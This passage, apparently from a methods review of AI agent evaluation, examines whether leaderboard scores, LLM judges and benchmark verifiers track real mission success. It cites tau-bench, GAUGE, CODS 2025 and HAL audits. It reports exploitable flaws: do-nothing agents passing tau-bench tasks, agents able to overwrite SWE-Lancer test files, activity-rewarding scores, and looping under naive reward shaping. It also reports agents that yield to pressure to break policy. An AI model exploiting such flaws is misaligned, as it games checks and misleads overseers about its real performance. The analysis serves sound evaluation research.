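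Mission difficulty might also explain these figures. Requests about maintenance records used an average of 244,000 tokens, compared with 35,000 for questions about forecasting tools. The hardest missions in the competition were also all about maintenance records. Long runs would then fail more often even if length had no effect on success or on the judge. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same mission would remove this problem.

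### Reconciling the results in *GAUGE*

Bodhwani and colleagues also asked three people who did not know the outcomes to rate 150 conversations on a seven-point scale. The raters agreed well with each other (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their satisfaction ratings had a rank correlation of −0.147 with success. Their ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return all had correlations with success between −0.17 and 0.17.

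The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, meaning an average rating of at least 5, and the agent failed in 23 of them (57.5%). Agents also failed in 63 of the 110 conversations with lower ratings (57.3%), so knowing that the raters were satisfied barely changes the estimated chance of failure. Bodhwani and colleagues also compare the 57.5% with a limit of 20% that a valid measure should meet. The failure rate in the whole sample, 57.3%, is a better comparison, because when most missions fail, even random ratings would exceed the 20% limit.

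These results seem to conflict with the judge's correlation of 0.94, but the figures describe different measures at different levels.

| Measure | Compared across | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| People's satisfaction | 150 conversations | −0.15 |
| Judge's grade | Individual conversations | 0.37 |
| Judge's grade | The seven possible grades | 0.96 |
| Judge's grade | 25 agents | 0.94 |
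| Satisfaction as rated by a language model | 25 agents | 0.84 |

Part of the difference is due to what each rater could see. The people saw how the conversation went, while the judge was also given the customer's goal and the agent's use of tools. It was instructed to grade whether the agent had resolved the request and followed company policy. Conversations it graded 5 or higher failed 20.0% of the time, about half the overall rate of 40.2%.

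Averaging explains much of the rest. The judge's grade for a single conversation predicts success only moderately, with a correlation of 0.37 for failures in which the conversation ended normally. Each agent's average covers roughly 150 conversations, so most of the noise cancels out and the large differences between agents remain. The correlation of 0.96 comes from grouping thousands of conversations by grade and comparing the success rates of the seven groups, which removes noise in the same way.

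The samples differed as well. The people seem to have rated conversations by 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their averages appear separately for each version. Even the judge did poorly on that sample, where 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted had failed. The evidence therefore supports using this judge to compare widely different agents, but it doesn't support using satisfaction to decide whether a particular mission succeeded.

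### Running probe agents

An evaluator can test a score by running probe agents, whose mission performance is already known, and checking what scores they receive. Useful probes include an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, one that generates as much activity as possible, and one that follows a scripted solution with no unnecessary steps. The score fails the test if a probe that never succeeds outranks a system that does, or if a probe that always succeeds ranks below a system that often fails.

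Two probes are enough to show that the medicine-delivery leaderboard measures activity instead of mission success. The first sends 20 messages, visits 10 waypoints and delivers nothing. The second sends no messages, passes three waypoints on a direct route to the clinic and always delivers the medicine.

| Team | Messages | Waypoints | Missions delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy probe | 20 | 10 | 0% | 40 |
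| A | 18 | 9 | 10% | 38 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 30% | 36 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 60% | 32 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 75% | 28 |
| Silent probe | 0 | 3 | 100% | 26 |

The busy probe earns 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 points and leads, while the silent probe earns 2 × 3 + 20 = 26 and comes last despite a perfect record. This test doesn't need a large sample, because one counterexample is enough to show that the formula can rank a useless team above a perfect one.

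Probes can also test a proposed repair. Raising the award for a delivery to 50 points would put the silent probe first with 56 points and the busy probe last with 40. But a busier probe that sent 60 messages would get 80 points and lead again, so no fixed delivery award can prevent this while agents can earn points for unlimited messages. Probes show only what the rule allows, so the evaluator also needs data from real systems to learn how often it happens.

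Competition organisers can easily test a score by entering their own starter code. Patel and colleagues describe two entries that shared the top public score of 72.73% in the planning part of their competition. One had only cosmetic changes to the starter code, and the other seemed equivalent to it. Other teams rewrote their prompts extensively, one to 12 times the original size, without scoring higher. If the organisers had entered the starter code before opening the competition, they might have found that the public score left little room for improvement.

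### Making missions harder or agents worse in known steps

Another way to test a score is to vary something whose effect on success is already known and see whether the score changes as expected. The evaluator needs to test at least three levels of that variable, such as low, medium and high, and should write down which way each measure should move before running anything.

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested its own measures this way. In its 900 tasks, teams of agents do software and data work, and the benchmark measures four ways teamwork can go wrong. For each measure, Mazumder and colleagues strengthened the pressure that should cause the failure and collected 150 scores from teams running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

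| Measure | What they increased | Low | Medium | High | Rank correlation with level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that break an instruction | Pressure from teammates to break it | 6.8% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) |
| Responses that rely on a planted false fact | Plausibility of the fact | 40.1% | 59.5% | 81.1% | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.55) |
| Private identifiers that leak into the next task | Intensity of the planted leak | 7.2% | 11.0% | 26.1% | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
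| Distance a marked identifier travels through the team, as a share of the full path | Separation between agents | 72.7% | 60.5% | 36.0% | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.14) |

All four measures moved in the expected direction at every step. A measure that did not respond would put the three levels in the right order by chance one time in six, so four such measures, if independent, would all do so about once in 1,300 attempts. The evidence for the leakage measure alone is weaker, because its interval includes zero.

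These results show that the measures respond to the failures they describe. That is a fairly easy requirement, since agents would be expected to adopt a false fact more often when it was more plausible. Mazumder and colleagues did not report how the measures correlate with task success, so the experiment cannot show that a team with fewer broken instructions completes more missions. Recording the success rate at each level would have filled this gap.

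They also sorted their tasks into easy, medium and hard by features such as the number of agents and turns. Most of the measures did not consistently worsen with difficulty. For GPT-4.1 mini, leaks fell from 5.0% on easy tasks to 0.5% on hard ones. Mazumder and colleagues argue that a complicated task does not necessarily put more pressure on agents to leak or break instructions. This is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if they had predicted the result in advance, because almost any result can be explained afterwards.

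Bodhwani and colleagues did measure success when they degraded an agent. They ran 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompt and tools. Eight had ordinary settings, some with mild limits, and four had settings that crippled the agent, such as a very low limit on reply length. The table gives averages calculated from the published results, with grades and satisfaction on seven-point scales.

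| Versions | Success rate | Judge's grade | People's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions | 65% | 4.24 | 4.17 |
| Four crippled versions | 5% | 2.25 | 3.35 |
| The crippled version limited to six steps | 0% | 2.70 | 4.64 |

The judge graded every crippled version below every working one. People also gave the crippled versions lower satisfaction ratings on average, and three of them received the three lowest ratings. The fourth, which had to stop after six steps, never completed a task but received the second-highest rating of all 12 versions. Its conversations ended before the agent could act, and each reply before that read as helpful. Averaging the ratings of the four crippled versions would have hidden the fourth version's high rating.

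How agents are damaged also affects which measures pass the test. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a free check that records only whether a conversation reached its normal end. Across the 12 versions, its rank correlation with success was 0.87, higher than the judge's 0.80, because the damaged versions mostly failed by being cut off. The correlation was only 0.51 across the 25 agents, because 96.5% of their failures ended normally with the task undone. An evaluator should therefore degrade agents in several ways, including some that leave them fluent and active.

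Testers can make the mission harder instead of damaging the agent. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the default simulated customer with six personalities, including impatient and distracted ones, the average success rate of the 12 versions fell from 47% to 27%. Agents succeeded 38% of the time with both anxious and sceptical customers, but the language model's satisfaction ratings for these two groups differed by 1.2 points. A leaderboard based on satisfaction would have ranked agents higher if they happened to meet more customers from the group with the higher ratings.

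### Checking held-out missions in the CODS 2025 competition

A score can pass all of these tests on familiar missions and still fail on new ones, especially after developers have tuned their agents. The evaluator therefore keeps some missions secret, scores every system on them once, and correlates the new ranking with the old one.

The competition that Patel and colleagues analysed had such a hidden stage. It was part of CODS 2025, a data-science conference, and 149 teams registered. Teams could improve how the agents planned their work, how they carried it out, or both, and all teams used the same language model. The public leaderboard showed the share of 11 missions an agent completed, as judged by a language model. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden missions.

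For planning, the public and hidden scores of 20 entries had a rank correlation of 0.69. For execution, the correlation across 13 entries was −0.13 (*p* = 0.71). The public leader in execution fell from eight completed missions to five, while two teams rose from five to seven. Patel and colleagues concluded that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance.

Although 149 teams registered, the correlation between public and hidden results rests on 13 entries. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* calculated a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive, zero or strongly negative. The competition therefore provides no evidence that the public ranking predicted the hidden one, but it also does not prove that the ranking reversed or that the two were unrelated.

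The human ratings in *GAUGE* show how much sample size matters. Their correlation with success, −0.147, is almost the same as the −0.13 from 13 entries, which rules out very little. But *GAUGE* has ratings for 150 conversations, so the interval runs only from about −0.30 to 0.01. If the conversations can be treated as independent, that rules out a useful positive relationship in that sample.

The missions also limited what the competition could reveal. Across all entries, agents almost never completed three of the public missions and never completed four of the hidden ones. In practice, only eight public and seven hidden missions separated the teams, and the top public score of 72.73% corresponds to completing eight. A team with a 75% chance of completing each of those seven hidden missions would complete between four and seven 93% of the time, so teams of equal ability could easily have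 produced the changes in rank that Patel and colleagues observed. The organisers had also selected each team's best public result, which tends to include some luck.

The hidden missions were also similar to the public ones. Patel and colleagues describe them as covering unseen classes of equipment, but many in their published list concern the same machines. One public mission was to summarize a chiller's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart was to summarize the events from the first week of that month. A stronger test would have used different equipment and many more missions.

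The competition also shows why an evaluator should check each component of a score. The organisers calculated each part's result as

result = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

where t-match is a measure of semantic similarity. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1. It therefore added at most 0.05 points to any result, even though its written weight was 10%. Putting t-match on the same scale as the other scores would have swapped first and second place, and also third and fourth. Calculating effective weights before publishing the ranking would have revealed the mistake.

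### Ranking systems by how well their scores transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a proposal led by an IBM researcher who also analysed the CODS competition, would make performance on new missions part of the ranking itself. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to choose those missions:

- Set aside a random part of the benchmark that has the same mix of missions as the rest.
- Set aside a whole category, for example by ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps.
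- Reword familiar missions, rename the equipment, change the dates or add irrelevant details.

Each agent would then receive a predictive-validity score:

PV = *α* × average score − *β* × variation in rank − *γ* × spread of scores

The second term penalises an agent whose rank changes between the three kinds of test. The third penalises uneven results across missions, measured by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The weights would be the values that best predict the rankings on new categories and reworded missions.

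The third term, which measures the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles, causes a problem if missions are scored only as passed or failed. An agent that completes 70% of its missions has a 25th percentile of 0 and a 75th percentile of 1, so its spread is 1. An agent that completes 20% has 0 at both percentiles, so its spread is 0. With equal weights and no variation in rank, the better agent gets (0.7 − 1) / 3 = −0.10 and the worse one gets 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.07. The formula would rank the worse agent higher because it fails consistently. Graded scores would reduce the problem. The proposal does not treat the formula as final.

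The proposal also states in advance which results would count against it, which makes it easier to test than most criticisms of leaderboards. Its main condition is that rankings on familiar and new missions correlate below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. If the correlations are higher, ordinary leaderboards already transfer well. The CODS execution result is below that threshold even at the top of its interval, 0.45.

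But noise can also produce a correlation below 0.85. If both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.6, their expected correlation is only 0.6 even when the agents' true abilities are in exactly the same order. Another condition is that the top ten agents under the new score and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists differ by one agent, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so a single change would count as support.

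*Beyond Static Leaderboards* did not run the proposed experiment or fit the weights. Its evidence comes mostly from one benchmark for industrial maintenance and from 14 studies that extended it, most of them unpublished student projects. The proposed tests compare agents' benchmark scores only with other benchmark scores, so a score that measures only activity could pass them. Testing whether scores track mission success would require data from real operations, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it raises. The proposal does not have such data yet.

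## When the record of mission success is wrong

Every test in the previous section compares a score with a record of which missions succeeded. If that record is wrong, the test can reject a valid score or accept an invalid one. *GAUGE*, for example, took its outcomes from tau2-bench, and researchers have since found serious errors in that benchmark and in its predecessor, tau-bench. Some errors are in the tasks or the grading rule, and others are in software that fails to apply the rule.

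### Task validity and outcome validity

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled an Agentic Benchmark Checklist from earlier audits and their own experience, then applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Under the checklist, a benchmark has task validity if agents with the target ability can solve its tasks and agents without it cannot, and outcome validity if its verifier passes a run exactly when the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

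In Sierra's tau-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow a company policy. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. It therefore scores 38% without reading the policy, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. The designers could have discovered this by running a do-nothing agent before release.

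The errors that Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured go in both directions.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on measured success |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
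| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The verifier looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | The verifier accepts padded answers and some empty ones | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke the checks for 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

### What maintainers have fixed

Zhu, Jin and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench in their study. Their code repository, uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, also has patches for the do-nothing flaw in tau-bench and the broken OSWorld tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard at Princeton University, now lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults on its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and it provides a version without them. The latest release of τ-bench, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, includes many corrections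 from outside audits, especially one by Amazon.

Repairs can change results a great deal. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports the effect on each task. The average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on another. The second rate fell because the old verifier had accepted outputs that the repaired verifier rejects. A faulty setup had left the old verifier without a correct answer to compare against.

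Some faults are harder to repair because the mission is ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports seven airline tasks in tau2-bench where the written policy supports more than one action but the verifier accepts only one. In one task, the policy allows compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. Agents took the change or cancellation to be a condition and withheld the compensation, but the reference answer grants it, and all 12 runs failed.

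GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on the seven ambiguous tasks, compared with 42.9% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it led by 64.5% to 48.3% on the rest. Removing the seven tasks would widen GPT-5's overall lead from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Sierra has revised all seven, but Cao found that Sierra changed the customers' instructions and the reference answers without changing the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule now have opposite correct answers.

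### Conversations that the grader never scored

Even when the task and the rule are sound, the record is wrong if the software never applies the rule. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found such a case by recalculating HAL's results for tau-bench from its published files. HAL had tested nine models with two scaffolds, one written for this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one meant for any task (Generalist). On the 41 airline tasks that require using the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggested that general-purpose agents give up a lot of performance for their flexibility.

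The gap came from how conversations ended. tau-bench grades a conversation only if the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human employee, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a last message and exited before either happened, and the software recorded the ungraded conversation as a failure. tau-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

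Liu replayed the ungraded conversations and graded them by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% across all its runs, and the gap between the scaffolds closed. With o4-mini, the Generalist's rate rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for Tool-Calling.

This correction still relies on tau-bench's lenient rule, under which an agent passes a task that requires no database change as long as it changes nothing. Most of the Generalist's gain came from such tasks. On tasks that do require a change, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The agent made the required change in all 23 of the additional passes on those tasks, so these are clear successes that HAL had recorded as failures. The tie between the scaffolds shows that they score about equally under the same rule, but it is weaker evidence that they serve customers equally well.

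Liu recommends that leaderboards show the share of conversations they graded beside every score. A reader who saw "30% successful, 51% graded" would know the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Leaving out the ungraded conversations would not have solved the problem. If the 51% applies to the same tasks, the Generalist passed about 59% of its graded conversations (0.30 / 0.51), well above the 43% it achieved once every conversation was graded.

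In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), the same kind of fault misled researchers who were training a controller to choose an agent's next step in tau2-bench. The controller handed the customer over in all 6,771 decisions, so it appeared to have learned nothing. But the researchers had cut off each trial conversation after a fixed number of turns. The evaluator gives zero to any conversation that does not end by itself, and only a handover ended one in time to earn a score.

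### Costs, logs and re-grading

Liu found three more errors, none of which produced an error message or an implausible number. The first affected HAL's cost column. One request to a model can appear twice in the logs, once for the outer software layer and once for the layer inside it, and HAL counted both. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 benchmark runs and correct in 46, so the error also changed which agents looked cheap. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Liu suggests counting only the outer layer and printing the ratio of the two totals, because a ratio of exactly two would reveal double counting.

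Another error put the grader's actions into the agents' logs. To find the correct final state, tau-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated environment that the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the log showed the complete correct sequence. An activity measure calculated from these logs would count the grader's actions as the agent's. Labeling each action with its source would fix this.

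The last error arose when evaluators scored old tau2-bench conversations with newer grading software. In four telecom files, the newer software failed to recognise the agent type and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, which lowered the files' scores by 59 to 82 points. Even a correct and publicly announced change to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu therefore recommends that leaderboard maintainers state the grading version used for every score and publish the changes after each re-grade. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) similarly compares tau2-bench results only within one release, because a later release changed both the tasks and what the verifier checks.

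HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November 2026 they had not changed the published numbers. Liu also proposes attaching a list of known errors to the downloadable data, because people who already have a copy will not see a warning on a website. The audit covers only two leaderboards, which is too small a sample to estimate how common such errors are. But both are carefully maintained, and the audit took only a few days.

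### Four evaluators and two human annotators

Organisations that use agents in real services usually have no reference answers, so they ask a language model to judge each conversation. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether this gives the same results as a benchmark's own scoring. The study ran two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, for 2,160 conversations in total, and evaluated each conversation in four ways:

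- The native score compares the final database and required actions with the reference answer.
- The model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- The policy judge is the same model with the company's policy added to its instructions.
- The commitment check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It uses no language model and ignores what the change was.

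When the model judge evaluated a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the native score only 56.2% of the time, mainly because it passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed under the native score.

To find out which evaluator was right, two people labeled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. The table shows how often each evaluator's verdicts matched their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

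| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Policy judge | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Commitment check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Passing every conversation | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The model judge was barely better than a rule that passes everything. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. Both judges passed all 11, probably because the conversations ended politely. The native score and the commitment check failed all 11, but the commitment check was almost certain to fail them, because Im's definition of these cases requires a change that the task did not call for.

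A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators considered the commitment wrong. The native score marked 40 of these as failures, and the commitment check marked 24. Most of the 29 that the commitment check missed involved a necessary change with the wrong content or timing. GPT-4.1 mini marked between 6 and 9 as failures, depending on whether it saw the policy and the full transcript.

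A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 34 of the 53 but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy to its instructions made it stricter but not more accurate. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

The evaluators use different information and miss different failures, so they are not interchangeable. A native score can also miss a policy violation if the final database is correct. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden violations in 8% to 17% of the changes that agents made in the airline tasks, even when the final state matched the reference.

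No evaluator judged policy compliance better than simply passing everything would have, and the human labels for policy are also less certain. The two annotators initially agreed on 65% of these labels, and on 74% after they clarified the criterion. One annotator was Im and the other was a colleague, so a more independent pair might have agreed less. Compliance with this policy therefore needs a clearer definition before anyone can claim that an evaluator measures it.

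### Why agreement cannot expose a consistent error

Evaluators often defend a verifier by reporting how well raters agree. Agreement can reveal errors that differ between raters, but not errors they share. A fixed rule is the extreme case because it is perfectly reliable even when it is wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* points out that a rule that marks any answer to "What is the capital of France?" as correct if it contains the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

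Adding raters helps only if they can make different mistakes. Two copies of tau-bench's grader would both pass the agent that does nothing, and two calls to Im's judge nearly always excused the same failures. It is more useful to compare a grading rule's results with the judgments of people who don't apply the rule. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed at 0.835, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A text-matching rule agreed with each of them at only 0.049.

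### Reading the logs

Comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels shows when the verifier is wrong, but often not why. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should routinely examine logs of what agents received, did and submitted. Logs can show that an agent found the answer online, that a missing tool made a task impossible, or that an agent did something harmful on the way to a correct result.

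In Im's study, logs showed why a safeguard blocked legitimate requests. A second model had to approve each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the second model repeatedly rejected a change because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950.

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on tau-bench's airline tasks, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to judge from the logs whether each run should have passed, and checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. *SABER* (2025), the study behind Amazon's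 corrected version of the benchmark, had already found many of these faults.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They interpret the increase as ability the benchmark had hidden. But the two averages imply a rate of only 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, which were half of the total. Removing half the tasks will roughly double any average if agents almost never pass them. The manual checks justify excluding these tasks, but only a test on repaired versions could show how many of them the agents can solve.

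The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate overall, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

Reading logs is expensive, because a single log can run to a million tokens and evaluators may have to read it several times while they refine their criteria. Kirgis and colleagues defend spending money on this rather than on more runs. They argue that a model reads a log only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing history at every step, and that reading a few logs carefully reveals more than extra scores. Their argument is convincing when the verifier may be wrong, because more runs would only repeat its errors.

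Another objection is that using models to read logs brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than completing a long task. They advise evaluators to write explicit criteria and check the model's labels against human ones on logs not used to develop the criteria. Im's results support this caution, since the model judges had access to the conversations and still passed most of the forbidden changes. *Measurement Without Validity* found that when three models classified research papers and quoted evidence from them, between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers. Human and model readers also need accurate logs, and many of HAL's airline records mixed the grader's actions with the agent's.

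### Correcting for a verifier's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a verifier errs, it is possible to correct the measured success rate. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of failed missions that the verifier passes, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of successful missions that it fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the measured rate combines the successes that the verifier recognises with the failures that it wrongly passes:

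measured success = (1 − FN) × true success + FP × (1 − true success)

Suppose a team completes 40% of its missions, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%. Solving the equation for true success gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true success = (measured success − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

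In the example, this gives (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40, the correct rate. The verifier also shrinks differences between teams by the factor in the denominator, so a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 7.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which evaluators have to estimate from human labels. With about 60 labeled failures, the 95% interval around a false positive rate of 20% is roughly 10% to 30%, so the corrected success rate could be from 30% to 47.5%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction relied on only three labels of the relevant kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

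*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this correction fails for a poor verifier because the denominator approaches zero. Im's figures for task correctness imply that the model judge passed about 97% of successes and 92% of failures. The denominator is therefore about 0.045, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate shifts the corrected rate by about 22 points. The judge's pass rate was 94.9% in the weighted sample and 95.6% in the full set, a difference that would raise the corrected success rate from 57% to more than 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an even worse case, in which a judge that misses most failures reports none at all, so its verdicts put no limit on the true failure rate.

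Using one correction for a whole leaderboard also assumes that the verifier has the same error rates for every team. Suppose a second team completes only 35% of its missions, but its confident final messages raise the verifier's false positive rate to 30%. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 51%, above the better team's 48%. Correcting both rates with the first team's error rates gives 44% for the second team and 40% for the first, so the worse team still leads. Evaluators therefore need human-labeled successes and failures from each team, or at least evidence that the verifier's error rates are similar across teams.

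## How to build a score that follows the mission

Once evaluators have a reliable record of outcomes, they can rank teams by the share of missions completed. They then have to decide what to do with everything else in the logs, such as costs, partial progress and each agent's contribution.

### Success first, efficiency between near-equals

Ranking the medicine-delivery teams by the percentage of missions delivered gives the order D (75%), B (60%), C (30%) and A (10%). Messages and waypoints no longer earn points, so the busy probe agent drops to last place and the silent one moves to first.

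Organisers can then use efficiency to rank teams that succeed about equally often. Suppose a fifth team, E, delivers 72% of the time at an average cost of $250 per mission, while D spends $400. Organisers who consider gaps under 5 percentage points unimportant would put E first because it is cheaper. Team B stays third even if it costs only $50, because it is 12 points behind E.

The organisers should choose this margin before seeing any results, based on how much a failed delivery matters. Treating teams as equal whenever the data can't separate them would give efficiency more influence in smaller tests. With 20 missions per team, the 95% margin of error on the gap between D and B is about 29 points, so B would count as equal to D and win on efficiency. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points for teams near 75% takes almost 600 missions per team, or fewer if all teams attempt the same missions.

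A margin can also make the ranking circular. Suppose three teams score 75%, 71% and 67% on success, and each is cheaper than the one before. If cost decides between teams less than 5 points apart, the 71% team beats the 75% team and the 67% team beats the 71% team, but the 75% team beats the 67% team on success. One solution is to group the leader with every team less than 5 points behind it, sort that group by cost, and repeat with the remaining teams. This always produces an order, but a team just outside a group ranks below every team in it, however cheap it is.

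Efficiency is a bad tiebreaker for teams that rarely succeed. Maintainers of the Open Agent Leaderboard, which compares complete agent systems, found that agents differ greatly in how they fail, and that some fail quickly and cheaply. Among teams that never succeed, a tiebreaker based on cost would rank a team that does nothing first, so organisers need a measure of progress to separate them.

### Capping partial credit

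A simple way to include progress is to give a completed mission 1 point and a failed one *c* × progress, where progress runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the final state. If *c* is below 1, no failed mission can outscore a completed one.

This cap does not protect the averages. Suppose *c* is 0.5, team C almost finishes every mission it fails, and team B makes no progress in its failures. Team C then averages about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and team B averages 0.6, although B delivers twice as often. A team with success rate *s*₁ can overtake one with a higher rate *s*₂ in this way whenever

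*c* > (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (1 − *s*₁)

which is 0.43 for these two teams. To rule out every reversal on a test of *N* missions, *c* has to be below 1/*N*, so that all the partial credit a team can earn adds up to less than one success. With 48 missions, that is about 0.02. Partial credit this small only breaks exact ties. The organisers can get the same order more openly by showing success and progress in separate columns and sorting by success first.

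Developers can use a similar cap when they train agents. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker reasons about the problem, and a Solver reads the reasoning and writes the answer. In one of their methods, both agents get 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each agent's score is then adjusted by at most 0.2 according to how the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent therefore gets at least 0.8 for a correct answer and at most −0.8 for a wrong one, whatever the ratings.

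### Potential-based shaping

Another approach rewards progress during a mission in a way that cancels out by the end. It comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often add rewards for progress because an agent that seldom reaches the goal gets little feedback. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a bicycle example in which each step loses the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that arrives. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist with such a bonus rode in circles around its starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with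 a robot footballer, where rewards for touching the ball outweigh the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, which is higher for states closer to the goal. Each move then earns

bonus = *γ* × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained.

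With no discounting (*γ* = 1), the bonuses for a run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ add up to

(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + (Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) = Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to the last potential minus the first. The same happens in a run of any length. If the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero, then

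total = points for the outcome − Φ(start)

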